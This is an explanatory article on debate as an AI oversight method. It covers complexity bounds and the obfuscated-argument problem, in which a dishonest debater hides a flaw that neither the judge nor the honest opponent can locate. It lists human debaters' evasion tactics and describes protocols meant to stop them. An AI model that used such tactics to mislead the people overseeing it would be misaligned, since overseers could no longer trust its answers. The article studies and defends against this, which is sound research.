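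Hubinger attributes to Irving and colleagues the point that debate reaches only NP without optimal play, but a commenter couldn't find this statement in their 2018 paper. In the abstract, Irving and colleagues say that direct judging, where a judge assesses one machine's output without a debate, answers only NP questions. Hubinger's conclusion is still reasonable, because a transcript that proves a "yes" no matter who wrote it or how well they argued is a certificate, which puts the question in NP.

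### How much of a debate must the judge read?

A polynomial-length transcript could still take a person years to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate the judge must read to pick the right winner. They measure a problem's size by the size of the circuit that solves it, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

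Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final output is wrong, some gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, because the first wrong value has correct inputs. Bob names such a gate. The judge reads Bob's message and the values Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. Naming one of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 20 + 1 + 2 = 23 bits. The general bound is log₂(size) + 3.

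The judge can't do much better when the answer depends on every bit of a long input. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so a judge who reads three bits can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 places across all possible runs. To be able to reach any of a million input bits, the judge must read about 20. Choosing places at random would save at most a few bits.

The same trick shortens every debate in PSPACE. Instead of reading the whole transcript, the judge has Alice write out the judge's own calculation, gate by gate, and has Bob point to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge then reads around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge can read so few. If the judge's calculation takes n² gates for n input bits, the theorem's bound for a million-bit input is about 43 bits.

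That is still very little reading, and proving that debate needs much more would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If a judge had to read log n + 6 bits to decide some problem in NP, circuits for that problem would need at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for such problems is about 5n.

Bits are a poor measure of a person's effort, however. Alice still has to write a million values, and the judge has to know what gate 734,201 is supposed to do. If the disputed step is, say, whether a medical study has a serious flaw, the verdict is one bit, but an expert may need a day to reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theorem predicts.

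### Can anyone build debaters that play this well?

All these theorems assume optimal play. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build debaters that play optimally. Assuming that P and PSPACE differ, optimal debate would solve problems outside P, and nobody can build a machine that does that. The commenter's objection implies that the existing arguments for the safety of debate, which concern only optimal play, don't establish that any real debater is safe.

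Other commenters thought the objection took the complexity classes too literally, since ordinary computers can already solve small cases of problems outside P. A laptop can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it could play either side in the debate about the primes up to 100. Another commenter pointed out that if people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside P, machines could never do anything that people can't, and nobody would need debate.

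These replies weaken the first step of the objection, but its conclusion still holds for large questions, where people most need help. One defender accepted that the theorems don't automatically apply to real models. He still found it useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and thought researchers should look for guarantees that also hold away from it.

Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't set out to mislead, and called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also described how training could cycle. Both debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one might start lying again and win for a while.

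They also wanted debaters to be able to win by admitting ignorance. Suppose the question is who wins a game, but the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim. Otherwise it stands. This gives the judge an honest "don't know" instead of a wrong answer, but only if Bob plays well enough to win within 100 moves whenever he can.

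Lechner and colleagues raise the further problem that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing how the judge decides. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never the right answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, but debaters who cooperate in testing the judge can do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

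A few mistakes by the judge can also lead to many more wrong answers from the debaters. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, a small share of wrong labels eventually leads to about the same share of wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debates the share of wrong answers can exceed the judge's error rate by any fixed factor. If the judge decides 1 per cent of debates wrongly, for example, the debaters might answer about 10 per cent of questions wrongly, however long training continues. These are worst cases devised for a proof, so they don't show how often real training would go wrong.

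Another way to answer the objection is to reduce how much computation the debaters need. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, where the original method could require exponentially many. They acknowledge in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that these rules cover a more limited class of problems. The prime debate suggests why limited computing power matters so much. Bob had to know which half of Alice's total was false. If he couldn't count the primes in either half, he might be sure the total was wrong without knowing which half to challenge.

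## Why can a false argument survive an honest opponent?

Debate exposes a false argument only if the honest side knows which part to attack. In the debate about primes, suppose Alice is wrong about 8 numbers scattered among a million. Bob can't count the primes in either half, so he has to guess which half to challenge each time. Each guess leaves out about half of the remaining mistakes. After 20 guesses, Bob has about 8 chances in a million of challenging a number she is wrong about, so he will almost certainly lose and her false total will be accepted.

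A long argument for a false conclusion can survive an honest opponent when neither debater can locate its flaw, though both may know that one exists. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest human debaters could often create such arguments in plain English, and said they had no remedy.

### Human debates about physics

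The team, which began the work at OpenAI, used people in place of AI systems. One person who understood a physics question defended the right answer, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson rewards lazy and wrong answers. The researchers expected that training a very knowledgeable AI system on laypeople's ratings would do the same, and they looked for rules under which honest experts would win.

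The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

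According to *Writeup*, the early debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided the weak parts of their case. When one had to say whether uneven density in the ice would matter, he or she asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that closer reading wouldn't solve this, because a judge who hears two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake can't tell which claim to examine.

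The team added a rule for each trick it found.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions | Debaters state a few short claims and object to each other's. Each new round covers one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Changed the meaning of a phrase | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Made true claims that together misled | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
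| Kept returning to the same question | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstated how likely a claim was | Debaters give probabilities and lose heavily for misplaced confidence |

The last rule uses a logarithmic score. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the dishonest one says 99.99. If the debater whose number turns out closer wins, the dishonest one wins 98 times in 100. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

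After online workers gave poor verdicts, the researchers also screened their judges. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they were attentive but still needed the debaters' help.

The penalty for choosing the topic is meant to favour honesty. An honest debater can accept it several times, because these choices lead to a clear mistake in the opponent's argument and a win that outweighs the penalties. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument takes the penalties and never finds a mistake. But the rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

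### No factor below X, none above X

Barnes and Christiano illustrate what happens otherwise with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors other than itself. It is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. RSA-896, which Weis factored in September 2026, is less than half as long.

Bob says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself. He runs a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test always works. The proof has two steps, that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is right. Alice says that the number has no such factors, and she also argues in two steps, that there are none below some number X and none above it. She picks an X for which neither debater can tell which of her two claims is more likely to be false.

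At least one of Alice's claims is false, but if Bob could always say which, he could factor the number. For example, the smaller prime factor of 8,051 must be below 90. If Bob can tell whether it is at most 45, then whether it is at most 67, and keeps halving the range, he finds 83 after seven answers. For RSA-2048 he would need at most 1,024 answers, which a computer could go through quickly. Nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time, so Bob can't always tell which claim is false.

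Alice's honest opponent can say only that one of her claims must be false, because his own proof is right. Alice can say the same about his proof. If the debate continues and she divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, claiming for each that it contains no prime factor, at least 998 of her claims are true, because the number has only two prime factors. The claim the judge examines will therefore almost always be true.

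Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat debate. Bob's proof is short enough for a mathematician to find any mistake in it, so Alice's failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is correct. But Bob's failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists, because factoring is hard. The judge could learn this difference and reject arguments like Alice's. The researchers worry about subjects where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

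Barnes once played both sides of a practice debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction both must squirt it equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a moving fluid to its speed, seemed to show that one would squirt it farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

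A judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument simpler and more convincing. The researchers didn't want the verdict to rest on that comparison, because they doubted that laypeople could weigh two long arguments in a subject they don't understand. They wanted it to depend on one small claim. When they wrote out dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without going through every claim.

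### Why the true and false cases look alike

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thought the argument was as likely to be sound as flawed, finding no mistake in those 20 steps raises the probability that it is sound only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

An honest argument may not look any better. Suppose it has 100 independent steps and the judge is 99 per cent certain of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In the false argument with 1,000 steps, any given step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A judge who treats those steps as independent calculates 0.999 to the power of 1,000, which is also about 37 per cent. The real probability is zero because one step is certainly false, but only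 somebody who already knows that the conclusion is wrong can tell.

To be 95 per cent certain of the honest conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.95 per cent certain of every step. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem with their honest arguments about physics. They wrote out less than half of each of two arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. For the honest side to win on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

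Random checks work much better on a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when a few of its supporting claims turn out wrong. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, 20 random checks expose a bad argument 88 per cent of the time. The arguments in the examples above are sensitive, meaning a single false step can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate if it is stable, or if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw. They believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

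### The conditions, and what they leave

A long, flawed argument causes this problem only under certain conditions. The flaws must be so few that random checks miss them, and neither debater can know where they are. True conclusions in the same subject must sometimes need long arguments in which every step has to hold, since otherwise the judge could safely reject all arguments of that kind. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if there had been one. Bob could convince the judge of this for his primality proof. In other subjects he might not know whether his opponent would have found a flaw, or might know it only from long experience that he can't pass on in a debate.

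The results that debate reaches PSPACE, and NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have it. They had hoped that an AI system's learned shortcuts would let it solve problems whose full solution would be impossibly long in human terms, and that debaters could explain only the parts the judge needed to see. They later called this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA.

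MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after the wizard who supplies a proof and the king who checks it. A question is in MA if a "yes" has a short proof that Arthur can check in polynomial time using random numbers. Arthur may err as often as the judge in an interactive proof, but Merlin sends only one message, which he writes before Arthur draws the numbers. In NP, the judge uses no random numbers and makes no errors, so every question in NP is also in MA. Every question in MA is also in PSPACE.

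Random numbers help with questions such as whether some choice of constants makes two long algebraic formulas in many variables agree everywhere. Merlin names the constants, and Arthur puts random numbers in for the variables and compares the results. If the formulas differ, the results will almost always differ too. Nobody knows a fast check that always works without random numbers.

The limit to MA means, roughly, that the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. A commenter suggested having them do so at the start, in terms the judge understands, and then letting each quote short passages from the other's text, so that the honest debater could always find an unsupported statement or a contradiction. One of the researchers replied that this works and is close to how they expected people to run debate in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters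 to write down. Barnes and Christiano note that for arguments of that length, developers could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker go through every line.

Amplification, in which a person answers with help from copies of a model, has a similar weakness. The person may break a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and so reach a wrong answer. Nobody can tell that answer from a right one without working through the entire tree of sub-questions.

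### What experts know but can't lay out in steps

Barnes and Christiano distinguish reasoning step by step from learning from many examples. Debate suits the first. They argue that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more answers than they could support with an argument a layperson can follow and check at every step.

An expert's concepts make an argument short, and the expert may trust those concepts because they have worked before. To convince a layperson, the expert has to argue without them, which makes the argument much longer and gives it a different structure. The expert may then be sure of the conclusion but unsure about individual steps in the long version, because they have no experience with those steps.

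In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a physicist who has found that reasoning about energy solves certain problems better than adding up forces. An opponent says that forces have worked better. To settle this by debate, the physicist could split all the problems they have ever seen into two halves, claim that the energy method did well on each, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But nobody remembers the result of every problem, and a trained model doesn't keep such records either. If the physicist is exaggerating, the opponent can't tell which half to challenge, so the evidence for the physicist's intuition is itself an obfuscated argument.

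Barnes hoped that AI systems might do somewhat better than people here. Human thinking may be hard to explain only because people gain little from making it explainable, whereas debate training rewards a model for reasoning it can explain.

For the knowledge that still can't be set out, Barnes and Christiano considered imitative generalisation, which tests general rules against the training data once instead of in every debate. In Barnes's example, people who know nothing about dog breeds label photographs of dogs by following written instructions. If every husky in the training photographs stands in snow, "a husky is a fluffy dog like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with snow in it" fit equally well. People find the second rule implausible, so the method ranks the first higher. The method requires people to understand the rules, and Barnes said that nobody had a version that looked workable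 for a large model.

### Can the judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano considered two ways a judge might recognize obfuscated arguments, but both would also reject some honest ones. The first is to check whether the argument differs from the debater's actual reasons for the belief. Obfuscated arguments do, but honest arguments often do too, because an honest expert has to replace intuitions with steps that the judge can follow. The second is to reject arguments that are long and depend on every step, but their own honest physics arguments would have failed that test.

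A commenter proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. The researchers thought this was the obvious next step, but expected that the honest debater's reasons would often be hard to defend, such as a feeling that this approach to the problem makes things messy. Barnes told Filan that she might notice that an argument in mechanics looked fishy, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. A lay judge is in that position from the start.

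*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way to test a debater with planted questions. In the factoring case, Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in various ranges. If the copy says there are none in a range where Bob knows there is one, he has caught it claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

This works only if Bob can make questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows, and he can't always. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any text into a number that looks random. If the question is whether some text scrambles to a particular number fixed in advance, Bob can't plant an example without finding such a text, which is the hard problem itself. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. The judge could hold that against Alice only with good reason to think the two questions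 are equally hard, and the researchers didn't know how to make that idea precise.

Another suggestion is to give one debater more computing time and see whether the verdict changes. This should work when extra effort gradually improves an answer, as in a search for the best route. It fails for factoring, because a debater who has searched for a long time without finding a factor has no more to show than one who has just begun.

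These failures don't prove that no test exists. A commenter on the same post noted that the deceiver has to spread the chance of error over many claims, which is easy with factors but may be very difficult in most subjects. The evidence from physics is also limited. One of the researchers said they hadn't systematically had other experts look for the flaws. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and judged by eye that they would work, and that others needn't consider the matter established. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in that work and is a likely outcome of training in some settings.

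### Evidence from language models

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. Experiments since then have addressed parts of the problem, including the gap between knowing that an argument is wrong and knowing where it goes wrong. The olympiad study by Pandit and colleagues found that even GPT-5 did worse at naming the first wrong step than at judging steps one by one. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores the two abilities separately. Its binary accuracy measures whether a system can tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and its exact accuracy also requires the system to name the first wrong step in an invalid proof.

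*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives one reason why locating the error is harder. Its proofs rewrite an expression step by step according to fixed rules, and the researchers corrupted some steps. Models explained an error more easily when the cited rule didn't apply. When the rule applied but the result was wrong, a model had to work out the correct result and compare it with the one given. Within one class of the mistakes models made, the most common for most models was naming the wrong step as the first faulty one.

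A careful reader who works through every line of such a proof can still find its flaws. Nobody has the time to do that with an obfuscated argument, so these results show how the difficulty begins but not how bad it becomes.

In debates, the critic's ability matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weak judge gained only when the critic could tell right from wrong better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A critic who knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where gives the judge nothing to check. The tasks were code and logic problems that a program could mark. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used mathematics with automatically checkable answers, warns that results may differ on tasks people find hard to evaluate.

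In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models under debate rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to prevent obfuscation. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. Training didn't make the arguments more truthful. The models settled into strategies that exploited each other's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful.

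Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. But they used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that, before any training, sometimes couldn't even state a valid probability. Results from such a weak model can't show whether more capable debaters would learn to hide flaws, or whether the new rules would stop them.

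## Can the rules of debate be changed so that honest debaters win?

An obfuscated argument wins because the rules require Bob to point to a flaw that he can't find. Researchers have since looked for rules without this requirement. Each set they have found works for some kinds of argument and has drawbacks.

### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest change is to make Alice write out every step of her argument at the start, so that Bob can find a mistake by checking them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras studied this version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The question comes with instructions for answering it, some of which call for human judgement. Alice follows the instructions and records the result of each step. Bob then names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the earlier results it uses, and makes at most one judgement. Alice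 wins if the step is right, and otherwise Bob wins.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so Alice predicts what a human expert would say. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. This takes him little more work than answering the question, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The judge makes only one judgement, however many steps Alice takes.

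Alice can also write the instructions. If the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, Alice produces a plan, justifies it and carries it out, and Bob may attack any part of this. People judge debates only during training. Afterwards, developers would still run the debate, but they would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw.

### Judgements that vary

Experts don't always agree on whether a study has a flaw. The 2023 rules allow for this by treating each judgement as a random event with a fixed probability. Alice has to state the probability, for example that 75 per cent of experts would call a study flawed. A random draw with those odds then decides whether the study counts as flawed in the record.

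Neither debater controls the draw. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the draw is 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed in the record. The draw is random as long as at least one of the copies chose its number at random. Alice could report a hundred heads in a row when she made up a simulation's coin tosses herself, but she can't do that here.

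If Bob thinks the 75 per cent figure is wrong, he stops the debate at that step. The judge puts the question to many human raters and compares their answers with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough.

The judge has to measure probabilities closely, because Alice could misstate each one slightly, and over a long record the errors could add up to a different answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras express this risk as a number K. If the probability of each judgement is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" is off by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K and doesn't depend on the length of the record. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, so the judge can repeat the debate and go with the majority result.

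The number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the record, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the 2023 proof, it is about 20 million when K = 1, and doubling K quadruples it. The proof uses more judgements than necessary, but the judge still has to tell whether Alice's figure is within 1/600 of the raters' share. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 260,000 answers to measure a share near three quarters that precisely. The method therefore saves work only on long records in which small shifts in the judgements hardly affect the answer. The researchers also proved a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

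### When the full argument is too long

The debaters bear the larger burden, because Alice has to write down an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. In principle such an argument always exists, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and most computer scientists believe that any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this doesn't help much if the polynomial is large. If the number of steps is squared, an argument that takes the machine a million steps would take a person a trillion. A model may also have learned a shortcut that a person could check only by going through something the size of its training data.

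Arguing in stages would take much less writing. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI system, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. Explaining the whole argument would take a million steps. If Bob first picks one of the 1,000 steps and Alice explains only that one, she writes 2,000. But Bob has to know which step to pick, so Alice can again hide a flaw where neither of them can find it.

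### Letting Bob answer with probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents rules that let Bob express doubt without saying where the mistake is. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She also splits the question into sub-claims, and Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.

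A random draw from these new probabilities settles the bet, so Alice profits on average if Bob's two estimates conflict in the direction she named. She then picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process on it, raising the stakes by a fixed factor each round. In the last round, a person's judgement settles the bet.

In the factoring example, Alice claims that a product of two secret primes is itself prime. She splits the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a prime factor. Bob knows that exactly one of them does, but not which, so he gives each of the ten possible cases a probability of 10 per cent. Together these imply that Alice's claim is certainly false. Bob said the same at the start, so Alice has no contradiction to exploit. The rules require probabilities for combinations of outcomes across the ranges because ten independent chances of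 10 per cent would leave a 35 per cent chance that all the ranges are empty.

Alice now has to pick a range and bet on it. If she bets that 10 per cent is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the flaw doesn't help her, because Bob never has to find it.

Alice also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Against a good Bob, this is her only reward on average, so she does best by answering correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a good enough Bob always exists and needs only somewhat more computation than Alice. The proof starts with a Bob who thinks every combination is equally likely. It corrects his probabilities whenever Alice can tell them from the truth, which can happen only a limited number of times.

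Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could build Bob this way, and training has to find him by other means. The proof's bound on his size also includes a factor of eight for every sub-claim in a split, which comes to about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The method is therefore meant for splits into a few sub-claims at a time.

### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

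Now suppose Alice is right, and her conclusion follows only if all ten of her sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same reply he gave honestly about the prime factors, that exactly one sub-claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice knows that all ten are true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate that it is 90% likely to be true is only 10 points too low, so she earns very little. The rules can't reward her here without also rewarding the liar in the factoring case.

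Alice does much better if her conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 66 of 99 do. To make the conclusion false, Bob has to treat at least 17 of the 66 as wrong in every scenario he considers possible. That means giving the supporting studies, on average, at least about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong. Alice can then pick a study where his estimate is off by at least that much.

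The stability requirement measures this difference with a number, ρ (rho). If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most some amount, his probability for the conclusion can be off by at most ρ times that amount. For a majority vote with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all ten sub-claims, it is 10. The stakes are multiplied by ρ each round, so when Bob's lie conflicts with a person's judgement or with his own earlier figures, Alice wins more than she lost in earlier rounds.

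Alice also has to know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. If she does and the argument is stable, she can defend a true answer no matter how Bob plays. If the argument is unstable, a skilled Bob can still defeat false answers, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Developers can also tell whether training has worked from Alice's average winnings, because they know in advance roughly what an honest Alice should earn.

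That amount is small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can count on 1/256 of the stake in the final round, and training has to detect this amount among much larger wins and losses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that Bob adapts fully to whatever Alice does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her. The experiment in which a very small Llama model failed to become more truthful used these rules.

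The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chances of one sub-claim being true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the chance of each sub-claim being true without knowing those answers. The two can be very different. In the factoring example, each range has a 10 per cent chance of holding the factor, but if the first nine are empty, the tenth is certain to hold it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

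### Weighted random checks

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published simpler rules for the same kinds of argument in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Everyone first agrees on how answers to sub-claims combine into a verdict, for example by majority vote. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that the verdict is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and they debate that one next. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the sub-claim they have reached, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

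Their example is an AI system that does social science research and defends a statistical assumption by saying that most correct papers in the field support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If she is lying and the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it. Checking one of the 66 at random catches her at least one time in four.

If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false answer is enough to change the majority. Bob might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the false answer with a random check, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. He therefore objects that the claim is too sensitive. This seems fair, since a 50–49 majority deserves little trust when each vote is a matter of judgement.

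For more complicated rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. This sum measures the argument's sensitivity. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sum.

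| Alice's claim about 99 papers | False answers needed to change the verdict | Weight of each supporting paper | Sensitivity | Cubed, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 1/17 | just under 4 | 64 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all must | 1 | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose Alice's claim requires that most of the papers support it, and she says 66 do, and that one particular data set is genuine. The data set gets a weight of 1 and each supporting paper 1/17, for a total of about 4.9. Bob then checks the data set in about 20 per cent of debates, and has at least a 20 per cent chance of catching Alice whether she lies about the data set or the majority. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method is equally likely to check any answer, so a claim that depends on one answer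 out of 100 would count as fragile.

The judge saves more work when claims are split over several levels. Suppose the verdict on each paper depends on 99 further sub-claims, and each of those on 99 more, which makes 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice's answer is false and no split has a sensitivity above 4, Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, and so at least a one in 64 chance of catching her in each debate. With one judgement per debate, 191 debates give the judge at least a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie.

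Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. He doesn't have to estimate any probabilities or, as in the original game, know which sub-claims are false. The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each question, not just on average, and each debater does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does.

In the theorem, the judge's verdicts are correct by definition. If the judge rejected 1 per cent of true claims by mistake, an honest Alice would win all 191 debates only about 15 per cent of the time. The judge would instead have to look at the share of debates Alice loses, which would be about 1 per cent if she were honest and at least 2.5 per cent if she were lying. Telling these rates apart reliably takes roughly 800 debates, provided the mistakes are random. If the mistakes always fell on the same kind of claim,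 a dishonest Alice could use such claims to avoid detection.

The rules also don't help when Alice repeatedly splits an argument in half, as in the debates about long computations. Both halves must be correct, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, and 20 levels of splitting require about 2²⁰ (a million) debates. A person could check all million steps with the same number of judgements.

### Could better rules do more?

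Li and the other researchers also prove that no rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as an oracle. The result holds even if the judge sees all of Alice's sub-claims at every level and has a perfectly honest Bob to help. Together, the judge and Bob may look up a limited number of human verdicts in any order.

If the judge and Bob look up one verdict on the 66 papers, then however they choose it, there is some group of 17 papers that they have at most a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of picking from. If the experts reject exactly those 17 papers and agree with Alice about the rest, her claim is false, but the judge and Bob have at most that chance of seeing a verdict that differs from hers. Looking up more verdicts increases the chance at most in proportion.

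The same argument applies to the claims below each of the 17 papers, so the chances multiply from level to level. In the three-level example, a judge needs at least 53 look-ups to be right at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the experts think. The 191 debates are less than four times this minimum. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different questions.

The theorem limits the total work done by Bob and the judge, since its count of look-ups includes Bob's own predictions of what the experts would say. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge makes only one judgement. In that protocol, Bob would go through all 970,299 claims himself and bring the judge a false one.

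It applies only when human judgement is an oracle, meaning that it can be queried but not inspected. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgement, as methods like sum-check would require, but they suggest that some weaker assumption about how people judge might still lead to better rules.

### A judge who plays Bob's part

Bob's part in the weighted checks is so simple that the judge could play it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that the judge can do this in every debate where an honest Bob needs only polynomial time. The judge runs Bob's program privately, sends his messages to Alice, and then decides as before, so Alice is the only machine the judge has to question. An honest Alice still wins because the rules let her beat any opponent, and a lying Alice still loses because an honest Bob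 beats any liar.

The judge now has to do Bob's work too. In the caffeine review, this means reading the whole record, which debate was supposed to avoid, but in the weighted checks it means only a few calculations and random draws. A second machine is therefore most useful when finding the flaw takes a lot of work, and it saves the judge that work only if it is honest. The conversion doesn't apply if Bob needs more than polynomial time, as he may in the original game.

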